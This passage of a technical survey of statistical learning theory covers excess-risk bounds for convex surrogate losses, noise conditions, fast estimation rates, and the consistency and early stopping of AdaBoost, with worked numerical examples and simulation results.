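All these rates depend on the base class only through its VC dimension, which can greatly overstate what a vote among simple classifiers can do. In *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners*, da Cunha, Larsen and Zou (2026) use a more direct measure, the γ-VC dimension, which Alon and colleagues introduced in 2021. It is the largest number of points that votes can label in every possible way with a margin of at least γ at each point. It is at most a constant times d/γ², and for some classes it is that large.

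In October 2026 da Cunha and colleagues proved that bagged AdaBoost needs a number of examples proportional to this dimension, measured at a constant fraction of the margin γ, divided by the target error. Any boosting method needs a number proportional to the dimension at γ itself.

For decision stumps with a fixed number of features, the γ-VC dimension grows roughly as 1/γ instead of 1/γ², so at γ = 0.01 it is of order 100 instead of 10,000. The VC dimension of stumps grows only as ln p, where p is the number of features, but their γ-VC dimension grows about as fast as √p/γ as long as p is below 1/γ². Boosting can therefore need about ten times as many examples when there are a hundred times as many features.

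## Error rates from a convex loss and a bound on the weights

The exact rate for AdaBoost does not cover most problems with noisy labels. The error cannot approach zero in these problems, so a bound on the excess error is more useful. Combining the ψ-transform with a limit on the size of the weights gives such a bound.

### The combined inequality

Let F_B be the class of weighted sums of base classifiers whose absolute weights add up to at most B, and let f̂ be the function in F_B with the lowest average surrogate loss on the sample. The base classifiers, which have VC dimension d, may be small trees or threshold units. With threshold units, F_B is a class of two-layer networks with any number of hidden units, like the one in Bartlett's 1996 paper. Splitting the excess surrogate risk of f̂ into estimation error and approximation error gives

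ψ(R(f̂) − R\*) ≤ [R_φ(f̂) − inf over F_B of R_φ] + [inf over F_B of R_φ − R_φ\*].

Both errors on the right are differences in surrogate risk. Classification error can be split in the same way, but limiting the weights does not help with that split, because multiplying f by a positive constant does not change its sign, so F_B contains the same classifiers for every B. Bartlett and colleagues point out that, for the classes used in boosting and kernel methods, the estimation error of the function with the fewest training mistakes does not converge to zero.

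The surrogate loss does depend on scale. If its sample average is within ε of its expected value for every function in F_B, the estimation error is at most 2ε, because f̂ has the lowest sample average and the averages for f̂ and the best function in F_B are each off by at most ε. By the rules for Rademacher complexity, ε is of order B L √(d/n), where L is the steepest slope of φ between −B and B. A larger B therefore raises this bound on the estimation error, but it also enlarges the class, which lowers the approximation error.

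Suppose one base classifier is always right and the loss is exponential. The lowest risk in F_B is then e^(−B), and the lowest risk over all functions is zero, so the approximation error is e^(−B). With d = 10, 100,000 examples and all constants set to 1, the estimation error is about 0.01 B e^B. Their sum is 0.40 for B = 1, 0.28 for B = 2 and 0.65 for B = 3.

Lugosi and Vayatis give an example of what a larger B makes possible. The input is a single number, and each base classifier splits the line at one threshold. The functions in F_B can then rise and fall by at most 2B in total. If η alternates between 0.9 and 0.1, the best exponential score alternates between 1.10 and −1.10, so each switch uses 2.2 of that total. Five switches require a B of about 5.5.

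### Choosing B

For the error to converge to the Bayes error, B must grow with the sample size n, but not too fast. Lugosi and Vayatis proved that the error converges if B L √(ln n/n) goes to zero and sums of base classifiers can approach the lowest surrogate risk. For the exponential loss, L is e^B, so B can grow like ¼ ln n, which is only 3.5 for a million examples. The slope of the logistic loss is bounded, so B can grow like the fourth root of n, which is 32 for a million examples.

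Lugosi and Vayatis also proved consistency when the learner chooses B from the data by adding a penalty to the average loss. The main part of the penalty is 4BL√(2d ln(4n + 2)/n). With the exponential loss, d = 2 and 10,000 examples, this is 0.71 for B = 1 and 3.8 for B = 2. The second value is well above the risk of a score of zero everywhere, which is 1. They acknowledge that the constants need tuning in practice, and suggest choosing B by the error on held-out data instead.

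Their experiments support the trade-off qualitatively. They trained weighted sums of decision stumps on 100 to 500 artificial examples with six features. The test error was often nearly flat over a wide range of B, but it almost always rose when B was large. Flipping more of the labels lowered the best value of B. The B that minimised the surrogate risk on test data was close to the B that minimised the test error, even though the theoretical bound was far above the actual error.

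### Two kinds of guarantee

A margin bound uses the same limit on the weights for a different purpose.

| | Margin bound | Combined bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity it limits | R(f) | R(f) − R\* |
| Functions for which it is useful | any with few low margins | those with nearly the lowest surrogate risk |
| Needs a calibrated loss | no | yes |
| Can be computed from the sample | yes | no, because the approximation error is unknown |

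In the earlier example with η = 0.7 at every input, an excess hinge risk of 0.01 shows that a classifier's error is within 0.01 of the Bayes error R\*, but a user who does not know R\* still does not know how often the classifier is wrong. A margin bound limits the error itself but does not show that R\* is 0.3.

A bound on the weights limits the estimation error in surrogate risk, and the ψ-transform converts a bound on the total excess surrogate risk into a bound on the excess classification error.

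The proofs of the margin bounds do not use calibration, and the simpler bound R(f) ≤ R_φ(f) does not need it either, since it holds for any φ that upper-bounds the 0–1 loss. Limiting the weights keeps R_φ(f) close to its sample average whether or not φ is calibrated.

This simpler bound can be very good or very poor. Lugosi and Vayatis consider the average of N classifiers that each have error p below 1/2 and make their mistakes independently. With the B that minimizes it, the exponential risk of this average is (2√(p(1 − p)))^N. For p = 0.3, this is 0.92 with one classifier and 0.00016 with a hundred. But the minimizing B for a hundred classifiers is 42, and the factor e^42 in the estimation error makes the guarantee useless for any realistic sample size.

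### When labels are rarely close to even

The ψ-inequality allows for the worst distribution, which for the exponential, logistic and squared losses has many inputs where η is close to 1/2. Wrong signs at these inputs add little to the surrogate risk, but together they can add noticeably to the error. Mammen and Tsybakov introduced a condition in 1999 that limits how common such inputs are.

A distribution has noise exponent a, between 0 and 1, if there is a constant c such that every function f satisfies

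P(f picks the less likely label) ≤ c (R(f) − R\*)^a.

With a = 0 the condition places no restriction on the distribution, since c = 1 always works. (The 2006 paper mistakenly writes that every distribution satisfies "N₁", the condition with a = 1, where it should have N₀.) With a = 1, the condition holds exactly when η is never within 1/(2c) of 1/2, except where it equals 1/2. For values of a below 1, it is equivalent to

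P(0 < |η − 1/2| ≤ ε) ≤ c′ ε^(a/(1−a)) for every ε > 0,

for some constant c′. If η is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, this probability is 2ε for ε up to 1/2, so a = 1/2.

Even a method that can learn every distribution has a guaranteed rate only under some assumption about the distribution. In regression, researchers usually assume that the target function is smooth. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Distributional Classification*, Fiedler (2026) argues that smoothness may not capture how hard a classification problem is. A function η that jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 is not smooth, but the right label is easy to learn away from the jump, whereas a very smooth η that stays near 1/2 makes learning hard. Fiedler uses a related noise condition for support vector machines whose inputs are themselves probability distributions, each observed only through samples, such as repeated measurements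 of one patient.

Bartlett and colleagues proved that if a is positive and φ is calibrated, the excess error E = R(f) − R\* satisfies

c E^a ψ( E^(1−a) / (2c) ) ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ\*.

The proof splits the inputs by whether |2η − 1|, the added probability of error from predicting the wrong sign, is above or below a threshold t. We write S for the excess surrogate risk.

1. Where |2η − 1| is below t, each wrong sign costs less than t. By the noise condition, wrong signs have probability at most cE^a, so these inputs contribute at most ctE^a to the excess error.
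2. Since ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0, the ratio ψ(θ)/θ never falls as θ increases. Where |2η − 1| is at least t, the cost of a wrong sign is therefore at most t/ψ(t) times ψ(|2η − 1|).
3. The proof of the basic inequality shows that the average of ψ(|2η − 1|) over wrongly signed inputs, counting the others as zero, is at most S. Hence E ≤ ctE^a + (t/ψ(t)) S.
4. Choose t = E^(1−a)/(2c). The term ctE^a is then E/2, and rearranging the rest gives the theorem.

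For the squared loss, ψ(θ) = θ², so the theorem gives E ≤ (4cS)^(1/(2−a)). Ignoring constants, this bound on the excess error is √S at a = 0, S^(2/3) at a = 1/2 and S at a = 1. For the hinge loss, the theorem gives E ≤ 2S for every a, which is no improvement because ψ is already linear.

If η is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the constant c is √2. An excess squared risk of one in a million then limits the excess error to 0.0003, compared with 0.001 from the basic inequality. For this distribution, the worst function with that excess squared risk has an excess error of about 0.0001.

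When a = 1, a direct argument gives better constants. If |2η − 1| is at least m at every input, which is known as Massart's condition, step 2 with t = m shows that E ≤ (m/ψ(m)) S. Frank also proves a linear bound under this condition. When every label is certain, m = 1, and the bound for the exponential loss is E ≤ S. In the example where one base classifier is always right, the total at B = 2 is 0.28, so the error is at most 0.28. The basic inequality only limits it to 0.70.

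The learner does not need the value of a. It minimises the same surrogate loss as before, and the guarantee improves if the distribution is favourable.

### Why estimation can be faster than 1/√n

The noise condition improves the conversion from surrogate risk to error, and a separate argument improves the estimation error. Uniform convergence over the whole class cannot give a rate better than 1/√n, because the sample average of even one function typically differs from its expected value by that order. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher complexities*, observe that the algorithm will probably choose from the small part of the class that has low error, so the bound should measure the complexity of that part rather than of the whole class.

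Let f\* be the function in the class with the lowest surrogate risk, and define the excess loss of f on an example as φ(y f(x)) − φ(y f\*(x)). Let r be its mean. The learner can choose f over f\* only if the sample average of the excess loss is zero or less, which is at least r below the mean. For a single function, the sample average typically deviates from the mean by about √(variance/n). If the variance is at most Kr for some constant K, a deviation of r is likely only when r is at most about √(Kr/n), which means r is at most about K/n.

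With K = 1 and 10,000 examples, a function with r = 0.01 has typical deviations of 0.001, so it almost never looks as good as f\*. If the variance did not shrink with r, typical deviations could be 0.01, and the function could easily look as good as f\*.

A strictly convex loss and a convex class together guarantee that the variance shrinks. Suppose that, for any two margins a distance s apart, the average of the losses at the two margins exceeds the loss at their midpoint by at least μs². The largest function of s that can serve as this lower bound is called the modulus of convexity. Let D² be the mean of (f − f\*)². Since the class is convex, it contains the midpoint (f + f\*)/2, whose risk cannot be below that of f\*. So

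½[R_φ(f) + R_φ(f\*)] ≥ R_φ((f + f\*)/2) + μD² ≥ R_φ(f\*) + μD²,

which gives r ≥ 2μD². The excess loss is never larger in absolute value than L|f − f\*|, so its variance is at most L²D², and therefore at most

(L²/(2μ)) r.

Thus K = L²/(2μ). As the risk of f approaches the lowest risk, its losses on individual examples become almost the same as those of f\*. The argument does not require f\* to be a good classifier or the labels to be free of noise. It can fail for a class that is not convex, because two very different functions may then have almost the same risk while the function midway between them, which has lower risk, is outside the class. F_B is convex, whereas the class of networks with a fixed number of hidden units generally is not.

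Bartlett and colleagues cover all the functions in the class by grouping them by mean excess loss and measuring the complexity of each group separately. Among functions whose mean excess loss is exactly r, let ξ(r) be the expected value of the largest amount by which that mean exceeds the sample average. Up to constants, the estimation error is at most the value of r at which ξ(r) = r, plus a term of order K/n for the required confidence.

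Because the class is convex, we only need to consider one value of r at a time. If a function with an excess risk above r had an average loss on the sample no higher than that of f\*, some mixture of the two would have an excess risk of exactly r. Because φ is convex, the mixture's average loss on the sample would also be no higher than that of f\*.

For a linear class with D weights, ξ(r) is about √(Dr/n), which equals r when r = D/n. With D = 10 and n = 10,000 examples, D/n is 0.001, while √(D/n) is 0.032. The full calculation adds a logarithmic factor.

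*Local Rademacher complexities* also shows how to estimate such bounds from the sample, using functions whose average loss is close to the minimum. For kernel methods, a user can calculate the bound from the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between the training inputs.

Localised bounds are not always tight. Bartlett and Mendelson (2006), in *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"*, describe a class in which, for every sample, some function has a mean excess loss of 1/4 and a sample average of zero. The localised bound is therefore 1/4 however large the sample. But the function that minimises the sample average has a mean excess loss of at most 1/n with high probability, because other functions have much lower sample averages. No bound calculated from the sample can do better in general, because two classes can look identical on every finite sample even though the minimiser's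 mean excess loss is of order 1/n in one and constant in the other.

### The constants for four losses

The table gives L and a lower bound on the modulus of convexity for margins between −B and B. The last two columns show K = L²/(2μ).

| Loss | L | Modulus at distance s | K for B = 1 | K for B = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | e^B | e^(−B) s²/8 | 80 | 13 million |
| Logistic, ln(1 + e^(−2v)) | 2 | e^(−2B) s²/4 | 59 | 180,000 |
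| Squared | 2(B + 1) | s²/4 | 32 | 290 |
| Truncated quadratic | 2(B + 1) | s²/4 | 32 | 290 |

Bartlett and colleagues give all the figures except K, which follows from the other two. For the truncated quadratic loss, s does not include differences between margins above 1, where the loss is zero. The logistic modulus holds when B is at least about 0.44.

For the exponential loss, K grows as e^(3B), because the loss is steep at margins near −B and almost flat near B. The logistic loss is never steep, but it also becomes almost flat near B, so K grows as e^(2B). The 1/n rate is therefore of little use if B has to be large. With the exponential loss, for example, K/n shrinks only as n^(−1/4) if B grows as ¼ ln n.

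### Rates for weighted sums of classifiers

For weighted sums of base classifiers, Bartlett and colleagues found an estimation error of order

B L (L/(μB))^(1/(d+1)) n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)),

where the factor with exponent 1/(d+1) is replaced by 1 if it is smaller. (The published theorem has μ multiplying L in this factor, but the variance bound in its proof requires division.) There is also a confidence term of order 1/n for fixed B. For the four losses in the table, the excess error then satisfies

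R(f̂) − R\* ≤ c (estimation error + approximation error)^(1/(2−a)),

where c depends on the distribution.

For example, base classifiers that split a single numerical input at one threshold, with either label on either side, can label any two points in every way but not three, so d = 2 and the surrogate rate is n^(−2/3). If some function in F_B has the lowest possible surrogate risk, there is no approximation error, and the excess error is of order n^(−1/3) when a = 0 and n^(−2/3) when a = 1. With a million examples and every constant set to 1, these rates give 0.01 and 0.0001. Uniform convergence over the whole class would give only n^(−1/4) when a = 0, or about 0.03.

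The surrogate rate is better than n^(−1/2) for every d, even though F_B can have infinite VC dimension, but the advantage shrinks as d grows, and for d = 10 the exponent is −0.55. The bound also grows with B. With d = 2 and B = 1, the factor in front of n^(−2/3) is about 10 for both the exponential and the squared loss. With B = 5, it is about 24,000 for the exponential loss, 330 for the logistic loss and 130 for the squared loss. The bound for the exponential loss is then 2.4 with a million examples, which is too large to be useful.

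Blanchard, Lugosi and Vayatis (2003), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Regularized Boosting Classifiers*, studied boosting with a penalty on the size of the weights. They showed that, for a large class of distributions, the error converges to the Bayes error faster than n^(−(d+2)/(4(d+1))), which is n^(−1/3) for d = 2. They also obtained faster rates under the noise condition. With decision stumps, some versions of the method work especially well when the log-odds of the label are a sum of functions of single features, which is the only kind of function that weighted sums of stumps can represent.

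Blanchard and colleagues also found that flipping a few training labels at random can sometimes speed up convergence. A likely reason is that the best exponential or logistic score is infinite where a label is certain, so no finite B removes the approximation error. If each label is flipped with probability 0.1, η lies between 0.1 and 0.9, the more likely label stays the same, and the best exponential score is at most 1.10 in absolute value. *Two oracle inequalities for regularized boosting classifiers* (2009) also uses label flipping to prove faster rates when the base classifiers cannot approximate the best score perfectly. But random label noise can also ruin a convex method when the class is limited, as Long and Servedio's example shows.

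### Simulations

Bartlett and colleagues tested the estimation rates on artificial data. The inputs were spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube with coordinates between −1 and 1. Only the first coordinate x₁ affected the label, with

η(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−C sign(x₁)|x₁|^q)),

where C was chosen to make η run from 1/4 to 3/4. The noise exponent is 1/(q + 1). The score functions were weighted sums of the ten coordinates, with nonnegative weights adding up to at most 1.

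The losses had the form −2v + |v|^p plus a constant, the family also used to isolate the effect of curvature on ψ. On this class, the theory predicts an estimation error of order 1/n for p up to 2 and n^(−p/(2(p−1))) for larger p, up to logarithmic factors. Bartlett and colleagues generated samples of 10 to 10,000 examples, repeated each setting 25 times, and plotted the excess surrogate risk against the sample size on logarithmic scales.

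| p | Predicted slope | Result for q = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | −1 | very close for large samples |
| 2 | −1 | very close for large samples |
| 3.5 | −0.7 | looser match, but compatible within the noise |

Results were similar for four values of q between 1.5 and 3, as expected, because the predicted surrogate rate does not depend on the noise exponent. Every excess classification error was also below the limit from the ψ-transform. Since the theorem is already proved, this only checks the calculations. The simulations used a class with only ten weights, so they did not test the slower rate for sums of arbitrarily many base classifiers.

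### What curvature costs and gains

A loss with more curvature at zero has a worse ψ, but this curvature also speeds up estimation. The same family of losses, for which ψ(θ) is proportional to θ^(p/(p−1)), shows how the two effects combine. The next table gives the resulting rates, ignoring logarithmic factors, for a class with a fixed number of weights and no approximation error.

| Loss | ψ(θ) near zero | Estimation error | Excess error, a = 0 | a = 1/2 | a = 1 |
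| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 1.5 | θ³ | n^(−1) | n^(−0.33) | n^(−0.5) | n^(−1) |
| p = 2 | θ² | n^(−1) | n^(−0.5) | n^(−0.67) | n^(−1) |
| p = 3.5 | θ^1.4 | n^(−0.7) | n^(−0.5) | n^(−0.58) | n^(−0.7) |
| Hinge | θ | n^(−1/(2−a)) | n^(−0.5) | n^(−0.67) | n^(−1) |

At a = 0, the gain and the cost cancel for every p of 2 or more. Making the loss flatter improves ψ by exactly as much as it slows estimation. At a = 1, ψ no longer affects the rate, so the more curved losses are better. (The 2006 paper recommends a modulus exponent of at least 2 in this case, but its own rates require at most 2.)

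The hinge loss is linear between margins of −1 and 1, so convexity does not make the variance shrink. The noise condition can make it shrink if the class contains a function with the lowest possible hinge risk. *Elite-Driven Support Vector Machines for Classification* (2026) uses this approach for a new kind of support vector machine and obtains a rate of order 1/n instead of 1/√n. By the general argument in the table, the 1/n rate corresponds to a = 1. The squared loss gives a fast estimation rate without any noise condition, even when the class does not contain the best function.

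A problem with a single input shows why no loss can give a rate faster than n^(−1/2) at a = 0. Suppose η = 0.505 and there are 10,000 examples. The function that minimises the squared loss on the sample is the average label, which has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its excess surrogate risk is 0.0001 on average, or 1/n. But it has the wrong sign about 16 per cent of the time, which adds 0.01, or 1/√n, to the classification risk. Other losses have the same limit because no method can reliably detect a bias of 1/√n from n coin tosses. With η = 0.7, the average would be more than 40 standard deviations from zero, so its sign would almost never be wrong.

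No loss can therefore have both a linear ψ and an estimation error of order 1/n for every distribution, since the excess error would then also be of order 1/n. Frongillo and Waggoner describe the same trade-off for more general prediction problems in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses* (2021). Piecewise-linear losses typically have a surrogate rate of 1/√n, and the excess target loss converges at the same rate. Most smooth losses can reach a surrogate rate of 1/n, but the excess target loss probably still converges at 1/√n. Frank suggests that proofs of fast learning with convex losses may therefore need an assumption such as Massart's condition.

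Cao and colleagues write that their smooth losses with a linear bound overcome a "seemingly impossible trade-off". These losses combine a linear bound with smoothness, but not with fast estimation, because the coin-tossing limit applies to every loss. The linear-core losses of Mohri and Zhong have the same limitation. They are also linear around zero, so they lack the curvature there that makes estimation fast with the squared loss.

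## Stopping rules and the consistency of AdaBoost

The bounds for weighted sums of classifiers assume a limit B on the total weight, but AdaBoost doesn't impose one. The user chooses a base learner and a number of rounds, and the total weight can keep growing for as long as the algorithm runs. Whether AdaBoost's error converges to the Bayes error therefore depends on when it stops.

### Boosting as descent on a loss

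Let f be the weighted sum that AdaBoost has built so far, and let R_n(f) be the average of e^(−y f(x)) over the training sample. The size of the derivative of R_n(f) with respect to one example's score f(x) is proportional to e^(−y f(x)). AdaBoost gives that example a weight proportional to the same quantity in the next round, so its reweighting amounts to computing the gradient of the exponential loss.

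Suppose the base learner returns a classifier h_t with weighted error ε_t. Adding w h_t to f multiplies the loss by e^(−w) on the examples that h_t labels correctly and by e^w on the others, so

R_n(f + w h_t) = R_n(f) [(1 − ε_t) e^(−w) + ε_t e^w].

The slope at w = 0 is −(1 − 2ε_t) R_n(f), so the classifier with the lowest weighted error gives the steepest descent. The expression in brackets is the conditional exponential risk of a score w at an input with η = 1 − ε_t. Its minimum is at w = ½ ln((1 − ε_t)/ε_t), which is AdaBoost's voting weight. With ε_t = 0.3, one round lowers the average loss by 8.3 per cent.

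Breiman pointed out in 1997 that boosting is a kind of gradient descent. Two years later, Mason, Bartlett and colleagues, in *Boosting Algorithms as Gradient Descent*, gave a general algorithm, AnyBoost, that works with any differentiable loss φ. For base classifiers with outputs +1 and −1 and a decreasing φ, each round has four steps:

1. Weight each example in proportion to the steepness of φ at its current margin.
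2. Run the base learner to find a classifier with a low weighted error.
3. Stop if that error is 1/2 or more, because a small step towards the classifier would not reduce the average loss.
4. Otherwise add the classifier with some positive weight, the step size.

AdaBoost is the case with the exponential loss and the exact minimising step. LogitBoost uses the logistic loss and a step from Newton's method.

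Mason and colleagues proved two convergence results for a loss φ whose slope does not change too quickly. With a suitable step size, the average loss converges even if φ is not convex, and the slope towards the chosen classifiers shrinks to zero unless the algorithm stops first. If φ is also convex, the base learner always finds the best classifier, and the class contains the opposite of each member, then any limit point of the weighted sums is a global minimum. If φ is not convex, the algorithm may settle at a sum that no single base classifier improves, even when a very different sum has a much lower loss.

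They nevertheless chose a non-convex loss, the sigmoid loss 1 − tanh(λv), where v is the normalised margin. With λ = 3, an example with a margin of −1 gets about 1 per cent of the weight of one with a margin of zero, so the algorithm, unlike AdaBoost, gives little weight to examples that it gets badly wrong. In tests with decision stumps on nine datasets, the new algorithm, DOOM II, generally had a lower test error than AdaBoost, especially when the researchers added label noise.

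They also ran AdaBoost for 10,000 rounds on two datasets. The test error and the average sigmoid loss on the training sample were lowest at almost the same round, and both rose afterward. The exponential loss doesn't indicate when to stop, because AdaBoost reduces it in every round.

### Why a limit on the weights does not cover AdaBoost

For the exponential loss and a million examples, the growth rule of Lugosi and Vayatis limits B to 3.5. If every base classifier has a weighted error of 0.3, AdaBoost adds 0.42 to the total weight in each round and exceeds that limit in the ninth round.

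The weights need not converge in later rounds either. If some weighted sum labels the whole sample correctly, multiplying it by ever larger constants brings the exponential loss as close to zero as we like, but no finite weights make the loss exactly zero. As the weights grow, the bound on the estimation error soon becomes useless.

*AdaBoost is Consistent* (Bartlett and Traskin, 2007) compares its result with several earlier partial answers. Breiman proved that, under some conditions, AdaBoost converges to the Bayes error if it has access to the whole distribution. Wenxin Jiang found cases where AdaBoost does not converge to the Bayes error if it runs forever on a sample. In 2004 Jiang also proved that AdaBoost is consistent if it stops after a suitable number of rounds for each sample size, provided that the inputs have a probability density and the log-odds of the label are a continuous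 function of the input. The proof does not show how to find that number.

Zhang and Yu (2005) proved that boosting with early stopping is consistent when its step sizes are restricted, but AdaBoost does not restrict them. Bickel, Ritov and Zakai (2006) covered AdaBoost, but assumed a distribution for which its steps do not become too large.

### A stopping rule for AdaBoost

Bartlett and Traskin proved that the error of unmodified AdaBoost converges to the Bayes error if it stops after n^(1−ε) rounds, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1. They make two assumptions:

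- The base class has a finite VC dimension d.
- Weighted sums of base classifiers can approach the lowest exponential risk over all functions.

Halfspaces satisfy the second assumption for every distribution, as do trees with one more leaf than there are features. Stumps, which have two leaves, therefore suffice when there is one feature, but not always when there are more.

With 10,000 examples, the rule gives 100 rounds for ε = 0.5 and about 4,000 for ε = 0.1. The theorem concerns only how the number of rounds grows with n, so a user with one sample cannot use it to choose between these values.

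The proof compares AdaBoost's sum f_t after t rounds with a function f̄ that has nearly the lowest exponential risk in F_B, where B = b ln n for a small constant b. AdaBoost does not compute f̄. The proof first shows that, after enough rounds, R_n(f_t) is not much higher than R_n(f̄).

Let g be the difference between the two averages, and let ℓ be the total absolute weight in f̄ − f_t. Because R_n is convex, it initially falls at a rate of at least g along the straight path from f_t to f̄. The path combines base classifiers with total absolute weight ℓ, so the slope of R_n along at least one of them must be at least g/ℓ in absolute value. AdaBoost's next step then has size at least a constant times g/ℓ.

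The steps cannot all be large. For the exponential loss, the second derivative of R_n in the direction of any base classifier equals R_n, because h(x)² = 1. While R_n stays above some β > 0, a step of size w therefore lowers it by at least βw²/2. Since R_n starts at 1 and cannot fall below zero, the squares of these step sizes sum to at most 2/β. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, t step sizes then sum to at most √(2t/β), so ℓ² grows at most linearly in t.

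The squared steps have a bounded sum, so the values of g²/ℓ² do too. The sum of 1/ℓ² over t rounds is at least of order ln t, and g never increases, so g² ln t is bounded. Hence g is at most of order 1/√(ln t).

The rest of the proof carries this result from the sample to new data:

1. Clip the scores of f_t to the range from −b ln n to b ln n. Clipping changes no predicted label, and it raises the average loss by at most n^(−b).
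2. Show that the average loss of the clipped function is close to its expected value. For clipped sums of t base classifiers, the difference is at most of order n^b ln n √(dt ln t/n). With t = n^(1−ε), this goes to zero if b is less than ε/2.
3. Show that R_n(f̄) is close to its expected value, which is easier because f̄ is a single function chosen without looking at the sample.
4. Let n grow. Then B grows too, and by the second assumption the risk of f̄ approaches R_φ\*.

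The exponential risk of the clipped function therefore converges to R_φ\*. Since the exponential loss is calibrated, the classification error converges to R\*. Step 2 limits the number of base classifiers rather than their total weight, so the proof needs no limit on the weights. Step 2 also requires t to grow more slowly than n.

The argument for the optimisation step requires R_n(f̄) to stay above a positive constant, a condition that fails if the Bayes error is zero. Bartlett and Traskin's 2006 conference version excluded that case, but the 2007 paper covers it by letting B grow only as ln ln n.

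This proof gives an extremely slow rate. The optimisation error is of order 1/√(ln n), and the ψ-transform of the exponential loss turns it into an excess classification error of order (ln n)^(−1/4), even if the approximation error is negligible. Halving that quantity requires raising the sample size to the sixteenth power.

It was also unclear whether AdaBoost stays consistent if it runs for longer. With halfspaces as base classifiers, it can fit every training label after 8n² ln n rounds, and Bartlett and Traskin conclude that it is not consistent if run that long. Jiang's results support them in some cases, but a perfect fit to noisy labels does not by itself rule out consistency. A classifier can reproduce the wrong labels at the training inputs and still follow the Bayes rule almost everywhere else. Bartlett and Traskin left open what happens between the two limits, which for 10,000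 examples are just under 10,000 rounds and about seven billion.

The same proof works for the squared loss, but not for the logistic loss, which can be so flat that the lower bound on its second derivative shrinks as 1/n. Telgarsky (2013), in *Boosting with the Logistic Loss is Consistent*, proved that boosting is consistent with the logistic loss and similar losses, again without an explicit limit on the weights.

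### Simulations in which long runs did better

The usual advice was to stop boosting after perhaps 10 or 100 rounds. Mease and Wyner (2008), in *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting*, tested this advice on artificial data with a known Bayes error. The inputs were spread evenly over a cube. In one design, the more likely label depended on whether the sum of the relevant features exceeded its midpoint. In the other, the more likely label alternated across ten equal intervals of one feature. Each result averages 100 repetitions of 1,000 rounds. The last column expresses 1,000 rounds as a power of n, for comparison with the stopping rule.

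| Design | n | Leaves per tree | Bayes error | AdaBoost's error | Rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of 5 of 20 features | 200 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.246 | n^1.30 |
| Intervals, 20 features | 400 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.178 | n^1.15 |
| No relevant feature among 20 | 5,000 | 256 | 0.2 | 0.200 | n^0.81 |
| 1 of 5 features | 5,000 | 256 | 0.1 | 0.105 | n^0.81 |
| Intervals, 20 features | 10,000 | 256 | 0.1 | 0.102 | n^0.75 |

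In every case AdaBoost fitted all the training labels, including the noisy ones. The third row is the most striking because the only thing to learn was that one label was more common. The test error rose in the early rounds, then fell until it matched the Bayes error, 1.2 percentage points below the error of the first tree alone. A conventional stopping rule would have ended the run during the early rise.

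AdaBoost could fit the noise without much harm because, as Mease and Wyner point out, its trees can confine a noisy label's influence to a tiny region around its input. Jiang had proved that with only one feature, AdaBoost is equivalent to the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example. Jiang also conjectured that AdaBoost might do little better than this rule with more features. If each label is wrong with probability 0.1, the nearest-neighbour error approaches 0.18 in large samples, because either the copied label or the new one may be wrong. AdaBoost's errors of 0.105 and 0.102 are far lower.

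In the first design, eight-leaf trees did better than stumps by 3.1 percentage points, although a sum of stumps can represent the best classifier. The exponential loss on new data rose throughout the run while the test error fell, so a stopping rule based on that loss would have stopped AdaBoost after one round. After only ten rounds, most of the probabilities computed from the scores were below 0.01 or above 0.99, but the true values were 0.1 and 0.9.

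These results do not contradict the consistency theorem. With 5,000 or more examples, 1,000 rounds is within the stopping rule, and the theorem gives no reason to stop after ten. It also does not require the raw scores to have a low exponential risk. If η is 0.9 or 0.1 everywhere, scores of ±100 with the correct sign have an enormous exponential risk, but clipping them to ±0.8 reduces it to 0.63, close to the minimum of 0.6. The first two rows, however, fall in the range that the theorem does not cover.

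The simulations are a stronger challenge to the idea that minimising the loss explains AdaBoost's success. In a reply printed with Mease and Wyner's paper, Buja and Stuetzle recall an earlier experiment in which Wyner doubled every AdaBoost step. The doubled step is w = ln((1 − ε_t)/ε_t), which makes the bracket in the formula for R_n(f + w h_t) equal to ε_t + (1 − ε_t) = 1, so the average loss never changes. Yet with large trees this version performed about as well as AdaBoost on average. Buja and Stuetzle suggest that later rounds reduce variance by averaging many different trees, as bagging does, but they note that no theory yet explains this.

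Freund and Schapire also argue that a low exponential loss explains little, because rescaling any function that labels the sample correctly can bring its loss near zero. They attribute the advantage of larger trees to larger margins, which can outweigh the trees' greater complexity.

Other replies questioned how general the findings were. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani reran the first design with steps a tenth as large, and stumps then had the lowest error. With 2,000 examples instead of 200, the advantage of eight-leaf trees disappeared even without the smaller steps. Bühlmann and Yu used a model in which the log-odds were a sum of functions of single features, and stumps did better there too. They also found early stopping essential for estimating probabilities.

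Bennett found that when AdaBoost avoided overfitting, it did so for different reasons with stumps than with larger trees. With stumps, it used only 158 different ones in 1,000 rounds and converged so slowly that stopping after 1,000 rounds still counted as early stopping. With eight-leaf trees, it had already converged and was making only very small changes. Bennett also traced LogitBoost's apparent overfitting in one experiment to a numerical failure after about 375 rounds.

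Bickel and Ritov gave the clearest counterexample. They placed 500 training inputs on five concentric circles in the plane and used 200 more examples to decide when to stop. Early stopping worked well, but after 800 rounds AdaBoost was only slightly better than the nearest-neighbour rule. When they added eight irrelevant features, the long run did as well as the stopped one. This supports Mease and Wyner's observation that AdaBoost overfits more readily when there are few features.

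Whether a long run helps or harms thus depends on the data and the base learner, and neither the theorem nor the simulations give a number of rounds that suits every problem. Mease and Wyner and several of their critics agree that a user who wants a low classification error should choose the number of rounds by the classification error on held-out data, not by the surrogate loss.

### Early stopping in logistic regression

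*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) gives sharper results for a simpler model, linear score functions x·w with Gaussian inputs. The label is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x·w\*)) for some unknown weight vector w\*, and the true score x·w\* has a finite variance, so the labels are noisy. The inputs vary in at least n independent directions, so some linear function fits all n training labels, however noisy they are.

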